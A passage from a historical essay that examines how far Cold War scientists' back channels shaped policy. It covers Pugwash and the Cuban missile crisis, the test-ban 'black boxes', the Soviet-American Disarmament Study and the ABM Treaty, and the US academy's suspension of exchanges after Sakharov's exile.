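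The other informal contacts of that week show why appealing stories about such channels should be treated with caution. Bolshakov had been very useful to the Kennedys in 1961, but he had lost their confidence because he had passed on assurances that Soviet weapons in Cuba were purely defensive. Scali, who worked for ABC News, met Alexander Feklisov, the head of the KGB station in Washington, on 26 October. Many Americans later believed that Khrushchev had used Feklisov to propose the settlement, but KGB files show that Feklisov's report arrived too late to have shaped Khrushchev's letter of the same day. At the Moscow conference in 1989 the two men still disagreed about what they had said to each other, and it remains unclear which of them had suggested the terms.

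British Pugwash nevertheless repeated a strong version of the claim in a 2025 brochure, which describes the scientists' links during the crisis as "an unofficial channel of communication between governments". Rotblat's account supports only part of this. If he is right, scientists on both sides were in contact and officials on both sides knew about it. But a channel between governments has to carry messages from one to the other, and Rotblat describes only the planning of a meeting.

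### Russell's telegrams

Russell also intervened, but in public, sending telegrams to both leaders on 23 October. McMaster University points out that he told Kennedy there was "no conceivable justification" for the blockade but said nothing to Khrushchev about arming Cuba. A month earlier, in a press statement, he had asked the Americans not to invade and the Soviets not to send arms.

At first neither government seemed to notice. Then on 24 October Moscow radio broadcast a letter from Khrushchev to Russell, and reporters crowded into Russell's house in North Wales. Khrushchev did not admit that there were missiles in Cuba, but he promised not to make reckless decisions and, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Suggests Summit*, proposed a meeting with Kennedy. Officials in Washington regarded it as a serious offer mixed with a good deal of propaganda.

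Russell urged Kennedy to respond in a conciliatory way. Kennedy replied on 26 October that Russell should attend to "the burglars rather than to those who have caught the burglars".

By one measure Russell had better access than anyone in Pugwash, since both leaders answered him within days. But Khrushchev's reply was really meant for everyone who might hear it broadcast. Writing to a famous philosopher let him sound calm and reasonable without conceding anything to Kennedy. The telegrams did not produce the settlement, which McMaster University attributes mainly to direct messages between the two leaders. Russell himself told a friend that he had not altered the course of history "by one hair's-breadth", though his neighbours held a parade to thank him. He later regretted not wording his first telegram to Kennedy more gently.

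### Too little time for a meeting

People often call the crisis "thirteen days", counting from the morning Kennedy saw the photographs, but the scientists had fewer than six because they knew nothing until he spoke on 22 October. If Rotblat had begun telephoning the next morning, several days of calls would have taken him to about 26 October, and a meeting "within a few days" of that would have opened at the end of the month. The delegates would then have needed time to talk and to report to their governments. Even if everything had gone smoothly, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have heard from them around the beginning of November, several days after the settlement.

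The leaders themselves found communication too slow. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took much of the day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, because the staff had to translate, encode and transmit it. Two days later he had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", to avoid such delays.

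The Berlin crisis had lasted long enough for scheduled conferences to take place during it. In October 1962, the London conference was seven weeks past and the next meeting was not due until January. A group that meets once or twice a year can easily miss a short crisis, and calling an extra meeting is likely to take longer than the crisis lasts. The telephone calls were fast enough, but Rotblat apparently used them to organise the meeting instead of discussing terms.

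Some of the hardest problems were still open on 28 October, which is another reason to doubt that the settlement made the meeting unnecessary. Fidel Castro had not agreed to the settlement and refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans needed another way to confirm that the missiles had left. Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* describes the talks that the Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan held in Havana from 3 to 12 November to win the Cubans over. Kennedy did not lift the blockade until 20 November. Physicists liked to work on questions such as how to verify a withdrawal without inspectors, and if Rotblat is right, they already had permission to meet. They dropped the plan anyway, possibly because the permission was only for the emergency.

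### The black boxes and the test ban

The scientists' best claim to influence in 1962 comes from the London conference and concerns nuclear testing. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, American officials planned to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, or about 20 inspections a year. The Soviet Union had usually offered to accept three, but it withdrew that offer in late 1961.

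As a possible way out, three American and three Soviet scientists at the conference signed a proposal for a large network of automatic seismic stations, which soon became known as "black boxes". Each would hold recording instruments in a sealed container, which an international authority would periodically collect to read the data. With more instruments close to the source, experts could identify more tremors as earthquakes, and fewer would need an inspection. If the boxes reduced the unidentified tremors from 100 a year to 25, for example, inspecting 20 per cent of them would take five inspections instead of 20.

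American negotiators had already made a similar suggestion, that unmanned stations might supplement manned ones, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, FAS (1962). By November Soviet officials had repeatedly shown interest in the scientists' version. American officials were studying it too, but press reports focused on how hard it would be to install the boxes and make them tamper-proof.

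On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the offer was encouraging, but he noted a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet colleague that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean said the only figure he had mentioned was between eight and ten.

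This is the clearest case so far of a government using a proposal from a Pugwash meeting. Three months after American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed the boxes, Khrushchev offered to accept three. The case is a little weaker because the Americans had earlier floated unmanned stations, and he could have taken the idea from them. But the scientists had argued for a large network because it would supply enough data to make most inspections unnecessary. Three stations in a country as big as the Soviet Union would probably have identified few additional tremors, so they gave Washington little reason to accept fewer inspections.

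The participants were soon quarrelling in public over the scheme. According to the Russell Archives, Russell wrote to the *New York Times* on 25 November that the United States was unjustified in insisting on inspection, but he also criticised Moscow for refusing a separate ban on atmospheric tests. Kissinger wrote to the newspaper to dispute Russell's account of the black boxes, and Rotblat defended it from the conference records in a letter printed in January. Kissinger had been in Cambridge, so anyone in Washington asking what the scientists had agreed could have heard two different answers.

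The negotiations then failed over the number of inspections. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador about the scientists who favoured inspection, calling them government employees who wanted to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he gave another reason, that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was.

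In the summer of 1963 the governments settled for a partial ban. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. British Pugwash, which misdates the signing to October, says that the meeting that developed the black boxes influenced the treaty. But the boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty left out because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. The treaty's basic form came from the governments. The United States had suggested a ban of this kind in 1959 and 1961, and *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) dates two Western draft treaties, one of which exempted underground tests, to 27 August 1962, while the Cambridge conference was in session.

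A broader claim is that years of conversation with Western scientists made Soviet leaders readier to accept a test ban at all. Evangelista makes the fullest argument for this in *Unarmed Forces*. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found the argument powerful, particularly because Evangelista traces in detail how Khrushchev's position developed and compares the scientists' role with other explanations. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, also thought the case for Pugwash's influence was fairly strong, because people closely involved in the negotiations had credited Pugwash directly. However, he had seen only a survey of the literature and would want a more detailed study.

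There were certainly other causes. Kennedy wanted a test ban before the missile crisis, chiefly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. A researcher interviewed in IGCC's *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* argues that even when arms control follows a nuclear crisis, leaders' existing beliefs explain it better than the fright the crisis gave them. If so, scientists had a better chance of influencing the treaty before the crisis, when those beliefs were forming. This fits Evangelista's argument better than it fits the story of the emergency meeting.

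Contact between the scientists survived. In December the Soviet physicist Skobeltzyn cabled Rotblat asking to postpone the January committee meeting, but only because Topchiev was seriously ill, and Rotblat rescheduled it for February. In September 1963 Pugwash held its next conference in Dubrovnik, where Rotblat found the Russians "more accommodating than usual". In a letter to Russell, now in the Russell Archives, he suggested that this was because Topchiev's successor was easier to deal with and because Moscow was quarrelling with China.

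## The Soviet-American disarmament study group during Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

In 1963 the Ford Foundation agreed to fund a small group of Americans who would meet Soviet scientists regularly to discuss arms control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran the group, which its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS). It lasted twelve years, through most of the Vietnam War and the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. One of the boldest claims made for scientists' channels is that conversations in these years helped bring the Soviet leadership to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

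### A smaller group than Pugwash

According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, a catalogue of the group's papers, Richard Leghorn led the first attempt to organise it in 1961. Donald Brennan, who had sketched a weapon lock for Artsimovich in 1962, led the second. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, chaired the group from 1963 until it ended. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the country's main nuclear research centre. He also came to lead the Soviet Pugwash group, so the two channels had many people in common.

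The first joint session ran from 7 to 20 June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, more than twice as long as a typical Pugwash conference. The participants spoke off the record about international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. Between sessions the Americans met almost every month, and the two chairmen, Doty and Millionshchikov, exchanged cables. They already knew each other and could simply send a message, whereas in October 1962 Rotblat had spent several days on the telephone trying to assemble a meeting.

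American planes began bombing North Vietnam in February 1965. Millionshchikov still visited Cambridge later that month, but the next joint session ran into trouble. The American Academy lists it as held in Moscow on 29 March, which is doubtful because on 25 April the Americans were still preparing for it. Doty and Franklin Long, a chemist at Cornell, went to Moscow for two days in June, and the session may have consisted only of their visit.

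SADS then turned to other partners, meeting West Europeans in Bavaria in January 1966 and Indians in New Delhi that June. For talks with the Soviets it relied on Pugwash, which Soviet scientists found easier to attend. Doty later told the Soviets he regretted that the two sides had not kept in close contact for three years. The war had greatly reduced contact without ending it, just as both countries were starting to build missile defences.

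### PENNSYLVANIA, summer 1967

While SADS was struggling to hold a meeting, Pugwash unexpectedly became involved in Vietnam diplomacy. In June 1967 Henry Kissinger, still a Harvard professor, attended a small Pugwash gathering in Paris where participants discussed how to start negotiations over the war. Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist, offered to go to Hanoi. He took along his friend Raymond Aubrac, a former Resistance leader who had hosted Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, at his house near Paris in 1946.

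They arrived in July and met Ho and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong told them that the Americans had to stop the bombing before talks could begin, but did not have to announce the halt. Kissinger reported this to Washington, where Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took a strong interest. The government code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA, and President Johnson approved a message for the two Frenchmen to pass on. In it, the United States offered to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive discussions, and said it would assume that Hanoi would not take advantage of the pause.

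Johnson also suspended air raids around Hanoi from 24 August so that the Frenchmen could return safely, but American aircraft had bombed the city heavily in the days just before. Hanoi refused the Frenchmen visas, so they had to deal with its representative in Paris, Mai Van Bo, who would not meet Kissinger. In September Hanoi rejected the offer because it still attached conditions to a bombing halt. Johnson made the terms public in a speech in San Antonio on 29 September, and on 20 October Bo refused to see the two men again.

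PENNSYLVANIA passes the test of use more clearly than anything in the Berlin or Cuban crises. A president drafted policy around it and altered a bombing campaign to protect the messengers. It still failed, partly because the raids made the offer look insincere, and perhaps also because Hanoi was already preparing the Tet Offensive of January 1968. The scientists' network was only partly responsible for the access to Ho. Pugwash connected Marcovitch to Kissinger, but Ho agreed to see Aubrac, an old friend who was not a scientist.

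### Moscow, December 1967

That autumn Millionshchikov's side invited SADS to Moscow. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara on 26 October that he had heard that the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had cleared the idea. Official missile talks probably could not start before the American election of 1968, but scientists could begin at once. Doty admitted that he was unsure how the channel connected with decision-makers in Moscow. He also needed a new contact in the Pentagon, since John McNaughton, who had dealt with the group, had died in a plane crash in July.

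American officials took the trip seriously but kept their distance from it. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) describes a briefing on 5 December at which most of the government's Soviet specialists said the best result would be Soviet agreement to official talks. They also suggested how to explain America's new multiple-warhead missiles if the subject came up. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, then advised the scientists to find an interpreter outside the embassy. When they offered to carry some American seismic data to Moscow, he told them that the first delivery should go through official channels. The American scientists had therefore received a good deal of coaching, although Western critics often complained that Soviet delegates arrived with instructions.

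The Soviets sent influential people. Aleksandr Shchukin sat at the table as an academician, but the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies him as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. A second deputy head of the commission sat at the back of the room with a KGB colonel and a general from the General Staff who handled disarmament. Doty was reasonably uncertain about the Soviet participants' access, but they were better connected than he knew.

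*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' notes of the meeting, covers three days of talks, from 28 to 30 December. The Americans wanted to explain why defending a country against missiles could make it less safe. Suppose a country believes that 100 of its warheads must get through to deter an attack. If its rival builds a defence that might stop anywhere between 20 and 300, a cautious planner will assume 300 and build 400. If the defence then stops only 20, the rival faces 380 warheads instead of 100. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said the United States was already doing this by putting several warheads on each missile in response to the Soviet defences.

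Shchukin was not convinced that defences had caused the new warheads. He also found a weakness in a "thin" defence, which the Americans had said could stop a small attack from China but not a Soviet one. He said a system too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb and would stop nothing. He added that a defence aimed at a third country was bound to be ambiguous. Doty suggested equal limits on the number of interceptors and radars on each side. Millionshchikov was willing to discuss how to keep the systems small, but complained that "our information is also too thin".

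The Soviets had become more open to limiting missile defences since January 1964, when Jack Ruina, an American engineer, argued for banning them at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Millionshchikov recalled that his side had not thought the idea worth analysing at the time. Now his own agenda included ways to reduce missile defences and keep them thin. The Americans had wanted to limit only defences in 1964, but Wiesner now accepted in a paper the Soviet view that any agreement had to cover offensive missiles as well. Several of the Soviets remarked on this with obvious pleasure.

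The group spent the whole second day on Vietnam. Millionshchikov said he had not met a scientist in any country who thought the war justified. Kissinger, who gave most of the replies, said the United States would not accept anything that looked like a military defeat, but would have to accept a communist victory in a genuinely free political process. He also described a way for both sides to save face. A trusted intermediary could say he understood that talks would follow a bombing halt and that Hanoi would not send more troops south. Washington would tell the intermediary privately that the halt was unconditional.

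This was close to the PENNSYLVANIA offer, and Kissinger was in effect asking Moscow to mediate, as the Frenchmen had. Millionshchikov refused. He said that private mediators had already failed, probably referring to PENNSYLVANIA, and that the bombing had to stop first. Kissinger objected that Hanoi had said only that talks "could" follow a halt, never that they "would". Georgi Arbatov, the director of a new Soviet institute for the study of the United States, answered that the two meant the same in Russian. As it happened, North Vietnam's foreign minister changed the wording to "will" in a speech in Hanoi that same day.

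Nobody walked out, but when Doty asked on the last day whether missile talks would have to wait until the war ended, there was a long pause, and Millionshchikov changed the subject. Millionshchikov also said it was too early to put the group's questions to governments, because if he took them to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student and would not know the answers. Aleksandr Vinogradov, a geochemist, was gloomier and complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. The two sides settled for a list of questions to study.

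Six months later, on 27 June 1968, Moscow announced that it was ready for official talks on both kinds of missile. The Washington specialists had hoped for this, and the scientists may have helped bring it about. But three days earlier the US Senate had backed funding for an American missile defence, which gave the Soviet government a more pressing reason to negotiate.

### After the invasion of Czechoslovakia

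On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its liberal reforms. According to the State Department, Washington and Moscow were about to announce a summit and the start of the missile talks. Johnson called off the announcement, and the official talks did not begin until November 1969.

The scientists were quicker, and on 1 September, less than two weeks after the invasion, Doty, Long, Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky cabled Millionshchikov. Wiesner and Kistiakowsky had both been science advisers to presidents, so Millionshchikov could expect his superiors to take an interest in the message. Whatever the cable said about Prague, the four Americans had chosen to stay in contact with him.

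Pugwash went ahead with its annual conference in Nice from 11 to 16 September, according to the University at Albany's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, 1957-1972*. The organisers of the New Delhi meeting had cancelled it when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956, but by now Pugwash had eleven years of meetings behind it and a routine to keep up. The months that followed are better evidence than the conference itself that the two sides were still willing to work together, because delegates can attend a conference just to denounce one another.

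In late November Kosygin and Millionshchikov received a U.S. Senate study mission in Moscow. Two Soviets visited SADS in December, and Arbatov followed in February 1969. Around the end of that month Pugwash's executive committee met in Moscow to plan a conference at Sochi, on the Black Sea, according to a memo by the American physicist Bernard Feld in the file *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*. Rotblat was even inviting Americans to a study group in Czechoslovakia, where Soviet troops remained. Millionshchikov spent four days in the United States in April.

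SADS and the Soviets held their next full session in Moscow on 30 October 1969, the day after the Sochi conference closed and twenty-two months after their last one. The invasion of Czechoslovakia explains only part of the gap, because a larger meeting the Soviets had suggested for June 1968, two months before the invasion, had already failed to take place.

The scientists therefore stayed in contact after the invasion with little interruption. There is less evidence that either government used this contact while the official talks were on hold. From February 1969 Kissinger, now in the White House, met Dobrynin in secret, and the two governments no longer needed scientists to carry messages about missiles.

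### The argument over the ABM Treaty

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They also signed a five-year freeze on certain offensive missiles. In June 1967, when Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, Soviet leaders were still publicly rejecting any limit on missile defences.

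In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista gives scientists much of the credit for the change. American physicists explained at Pugwash and SADS why defences would drive the arms race, and well-connected Soviet colleagues took the argument to their leaders. The Soviet system helped because an idea that reached the top faced little public opposition.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) describes an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. These experts developed the theory of arms control among themselves, and the American government then adopted it as the basis for negotiations. The ideas later spread to the Soviet Union, partly through SADS. On this account, the scientists' most important audience was their own government, and meetings with the Soviets mattered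 less than Evangelista believes.

The 1967 meeting offers some support for both. The treaty's equal ceilings on interceptors resemble what Doty proposed, and the group's list of questions had separated the defence of cities from the defence of missile sites, as the treaty did. Shchukin, who had argued with Wiesner and Ruina about thin defences, later joined the Soviet delegation to the official talks and helped to negotiate the limits on them. Kissinger oversaw the negotiations from the White House. But a simpler explanation for the treaty's two types of site is that each side kept what it had started, since the Soviets were already building a defence around Moscow and the Americans were building theirs around missile fields.

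The order of events fits poorly with the idea that the Soviets learned from the Americans. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled that American officials had been raising missile defence with Moscow since January 1964, at the same time as the Pugwash scientists. His *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events* (2023) dates the first Soviet approach to 18 March 1966, when Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether Washington would limit defences together with offensive weapons. Dobrynin tried the idea on William Foster, the American disarmament chief, who was unenthusiastic. Moscow had thus privately proposed limiting both some 21 months before Wiesner's paper welcomed the idea. The Soviet delegates of 1967 may have been passing on a policy their government was already considering.

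Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to give up on missile defence. *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), on the blog Unredacted, describes the Moscow system of the late 1960s as designed to stop only six or seven missiles. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote in May 1966 that a few American missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. Soviet leaders therefore gave up little by agreeing not to expand a poor system, especially if the agreement also stopped the Americans from building a better one. Adler himself lists several such motives, including fear of America's technological lead, the arrival of multiple warheads, and the hope of moving money to the civilian economy.

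Evangelista's best reply is that bad technology does not lead to a treaty by itself. Moscow could have responded to defences that did not work by spending more on them. Somebody had to persuade the leadership that a better system would only provoke more American warheads. But Soviet scientists could reach that conclusion without foreign help. In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend Pugwash meetings, wrote to the leadership urging it to accept an American proposal to halt missile defences.

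Official negotiations then lasted two and a half years. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon's advisers valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat, a motive that had little to do with friendship between physicists. The scientists probably helped both sides understand the bargain sooner, and the change in Millionshchikov's position between 1964 and 1967 is the best sign of this. But both governments had strong reasons of their own to want a treaty, and they might well have reached one without SADS.

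### The end in 1975

SADS met the Soviets again in 1970, 1971 and 1972. It kept its access in Washington, and in July 1971, three weeks before a session in Moscow, the State Department gave it documents on the Middle East. The two sides were planning another meeting when Millionshchikov died on 27 May 1973. They postponed it until February 1974, and the physicist Moisei Markov took Millionshchikov's place.

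By then the Ford Foundation had extended its grant several times. Doty looked for money to make the project permanent, but the American Academy could not keep the joint meetings going. The last one took place in Moscow from 20 to 22 August 1975, and the grant then expired. Relations between the two governments were unusually good that summer. American and Soviet spacecraft had docked in orbit in July, and both countries signed the Helsinki accords on European security on 1 August. The group had lasted through Vietnam and Czechoslovakia, but it closed for lack of funds. The NAS did not set up its own committee for such talks, CISAC, until 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan.

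## The two academies after Afghanistan and Sakharov's exile, 1980–85

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Four weeks later the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped design the country's hydrogen bomb and had since become the government's best-known critic. *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980), a report in the underground Moscow journal Khronika tekushchikh sobytii, describes how police stopped the Academy of Sciences car taking him to work on the afternoon of 22 January 1980. The authorities sent him without trial to Gorky, a city about 250 miles from Moscow that was closed to foreigners.

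The NAS responded by suspending its joint scientific meetings with the Soviet Academy until 1985. During those years, it began a new series of talks with the Academy about nuclear weapons.

### The exchange before the crisis

The interacademy exchange grew out of a cultural agreement that the American and Soviet governments signed in January 1958. The Soviets had asked for a clause on science, and in 1959 the presidents of the two academies worked out the terms. Normally each academy nominated the people it wanted to send. Americans volunteered to travel or to host Soviet visitors, while Soviet officials decided which of their scientists could travel and told laboratories whom to receive.

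The exchanges mostly covered subjects that had little to do with weapons. In 1959 the Americans suggested joint research on cold climates, which would have taken visitors near Soviet missile sites and radar stations in the Arctic. An American geologist reported that "the Soviets froze up like permafrost", according to the historian Anna Doel in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (2025).

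The NAS measured the exchange in person-months, meaning one scientist abroad for one month. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history by the academy's research arm, reports that the exchange fell from a peak of 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. It attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, the government agency that paid for the visits. The academies had also held 23 workshops by 1981.

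Nine days after Sakharov's exile, Philip Handler, the president of the NAS, told Congress that the exchange stood at 100 person-months, or about thirty people each way (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). On these figures, more than half of the decline in the exchange came before the invasion of Afghanistan and the exile. The rest is harder to separate from politics, because the National Research Council's staff also found that money for work with the Soviets rose and fell with relations between the two governments.

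### What the government cut over Afghanistan

The US government ran a much larger programme of its own under eleven agreements, most of them dating from the détente of the early 1970s. In 1979 about 1,500 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's laboratories under these agreements. President Carter announced his response to the invasion on 4 January 1980, and three days later his administration told the Soviet government it was indefinitely postponing high-level meetings on agriculture, housing and health. It also held back a $10 million piece of equipment for generating electricity from hot ionised gas, which American engineers had built for a test facility in Moscow.

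From then on the State Department reviewed each planned activity individually. Thomas Pickering, the department's official responsible for science, gave the House of Representatives examples. The department turned away a Soviet delegation on science policy because a deputy minister was leading it. An American group dropped a trip to discuss coal mining because the trip offered too little scientific benefit. But Soviet experts on fire safety in buildings could still come, and six Americans were going to the Soviet Union for a meeting on cancer.

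The government left the agreements in force. Pickering explained that a low level of activity would keep the arrangements working and give the Americans who chaired the joint working groups a reason to stay in their posts. This was sensible, since some of the exchanges had taken years to develop and Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, thought they had only recently begun to produce benefits. Press said Soviet data on nuclear fusion had saved the United States about $10 million and up to two years of experiments.

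### The council's vote

Handler was in China with Press and Pickering, arranging exchanges with Chinese scientists, when he heard about Sakharov's exile. The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow* quotes the statement he dictated from there, which called the exile "an act of deliberate bad will". Eighty-five physicists from Harvard and MIT sent the Soviet Academy a telegram warning that exchanges would suffer. By early February the NAS was putting off group activities, an official there told The Harvard Crimson.

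On 25 February the NAS council made this formal, voting 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, as Nature reported in *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Some of the three dissenters apparently wanted stronger measures. The first meeting suspended was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, due to open in early March with 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists.

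Handler gave the official reason most fully that December, at a conference on European security in Madrid. In *Statement by Philip Handler* (1980), he said that the invasion of Afghanistan was the business of governments and had no effect on the interacademy exchange, but that the exile of Sakharov was "quite another matter". The council had told the Soviets that it would review the situation after six months. When it did, it found no improvement in the condition of Sakharov and other persecuted scientists, and it suspended the meetings indefinitely.

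In January, the academy's responses to Afghanistan and to Sakharov's exile were harder to separate. Handler told Congress that month that the academy agreed with the State Department's policy of deferring high-level exchanges, a response to Afghanistan, and would "accordingly" defer its own seminars. Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community* notes that the department had announced the policy before the exile. Sakharov had also publicly criticised the invasion shortly before the police detained him, so the invasion probably led to his exile.

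Even so, Sakharov was very likely the decisive cause. The council's telegram to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy, asked for Sakharov's safety and freedom of movement, and the council made the review depend on the treatment of scientists. American scientists had kept up their contacts after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Moscow had not exiled a foreign member of the NAS. The National Research Council dates Sakharov's exile to 1979, but it happened in January 1980, after both the invasion of Afghanistan and Carter's cuts.

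### What the academy spared

The council exempted individual visits from the suspension, leaving them to each scientist's conscience. Handler explained in Madrid that the academy chose the topics and participants of the joint symposia, so it could suspend the symposia without deciding for anyone else. He admitted that they were the better half of the programme. They brought together about fifteen people from each side in fields where both countries were strong, such as theoretical astrophysics, whereas the individual visits had always included some "scientific tourism".

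The NAS left the matter to individual conscience, but when a scientist who had already planned a trip telephoned to ask what its president, Handler, would do, Handler said that he would not go. Hosts for Soviet visitors also became hard to find, although the NAS still filled the 1980 quota in both directions.

David Apirion, a microbiologist at Washington University in St Louis, spent a month in the Soviet Union on an exchange in 1980. He openly visited refuseniks, people whom the government had refused permission to emigrate, and raised their situation at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. The authorities jailed him for a night. He never took part in the exchanges again and condemned them as unethical, Doel reports.

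John Imbrie of Brown University had to decide whether to attend a symposium in Siberia that July, held under the governments' environmental agreement. He polled the other climate scientists on his team. One wanted to make "a small personal protest", while another was more frightened by the war propaganda in the United States. The State Department quietly offered them a way to withdraw, but four went. The environmental programme continued, and many Americans who took part remember the 1980s as its best years.

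### The argument over a boycott

Many American scientists wanted to go further than the council. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980) invited individuals to pledge not to take part in official exchanges until Sakharov was free. The federation, founded by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, sent a questionnaire to 1,280 members of the NAS. In about eight days 260 replied, and three quarters of them, about 195, chose the pledge. Half of those who replied would also have supported cutting off all government-funded exchange. Those who chose the pledge made up about 15 per cent of the people polled, and people who answer such a questionnaire quickly tend to feel strongly. By December, according to Handler, about 8,000 American scientists had told Soviet officials that they would not take part in exchanges.

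Valentin Turchin, an émigré computer scientist who had led the Moscow section of Amnesty International, made the most ambitious case for a boycott. He argued that Soviet moderates liked the West no better than the hardliners did, but were more afraid that it would retaliate. In his view, every real penalty therefore helped the moderates, while every concession made the hardliners look right. Western supporters of détente assumed instead that shows of goodwill would help the moderates. Turchin recommended suspending all contacts for a fixed term, perhaps a year, and then deciding whether to continue based on Moscow's behavior.

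The argument holds only if the penalty hurt Soviet leaders. Losing a few symposia was minor compared with fighting a war, and there is little sign that they worried much about it. Press told Congress that scientists would be naive to think that their contacts could influence the Politburo's decisions on Afghanistan or Sakharov. If he was right, withdrawing the contacts was unlikely to influence those decisions either.

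Press did think American pressure had achieved smaller things. The Soviets had started to send younger scientists and Jewish scientists, where earlier they had sent mostly officials. An earlier threat may also have protected Sakharov. In September 1973, during a press campaign against him, Handler cabled the Soviet Academy that harassing or detaining Sakharov would have severe effects on scientific relations. The Federation of American Scientists reported that people credited this telegram with preventing his expulsion from the Academy. In 1980 he was still a member, but the threat had not prevented his exile, and the NAS had to either carry out the threat or show that it was empty.

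The first argument for continuing contact was that ending it would punish Soviet colleagues who had no part in Sakharov's exile, which Handler did not want to do. Visitors could also meet dissidents, and they learned things about Soviet research that did not appear in journals. Kip Thorne, a Caltech physicist who kept up a ten-year-old project on gravitational waves with Vladimir Braginsky in Moscow, told Physics Today that contact between individual scientists mattered most when other channels were breaking down.

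The same disagreement arose over an international scientific forum in Hamburg in February 1980, where 35 countries were to discuss cooperation. Turchin wanted the Americans to stay away unless Moscow released several prisoners. Handler went. The final statement described respect for human rights as one of the foundations of scientific cooperation but did not mention Sakharov. The Soviet delegates and all the others accepted this wording, but ten months later Handler had to tell the Madrid conference that matters seemed even worse. Neither attending nor boycotting had yet improved the situation of the people that both sides of the disagreement wanted to help.

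The federation's pledge did not cover personal contacts or meetings on questions of war and peace, such as Pugwash. The federation argued that these became more important as the Cold War grew worse. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had long advised the government on weapons, signed the pledge in early 1980. In the autumn of 1982 he was in Moscow with an NAS delegation to discuss arms control.

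### Permission from the party Secretariat

The plan for that delegation predated the crisis. When Handler visited Moscow in September 1979, he and Aleksandrov tentatively agreed to set up a joint working group on new approaches to arms control. In May 1980, less than three months after the council had suspended all new initiatives, the NAS founded the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). It had sixteen members and was chaired by Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. The council exempted the talks from the suspension because it considered them so important.

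Pugwash was still meeting, individual scientists were still travelling and the environmental programme was still running, so the National Academies' current description of CISAC as having provided communication "when no other channel existed" is too strong. But none of these gave the two academies a way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other, and SADS, which had once done something similar, had closed five years earlier.

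CISAC needed a Soviet partner, so the NAS proposed talks to the Soviet Academy at meetings in Moscow in June and in the United States in August. The Soviet Academy could not agree without permission, and that December it put the proposal to the leadership of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU). The CPSU Central Committee's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (1980) is a translated excerpt from the top-secret file.

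On 16 December five secretaries of the Central Committee, including Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, voted on the request. All five favoured holding preliminary talks in Moscow in January 1981. They told the Academy to propose a delegation and instructions for it, agree these with the Central Committee's science department and the Foreign Ministry, and then send them back to the Central Committee for confirmation. Copies of the decision went to Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and apparently to Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister.

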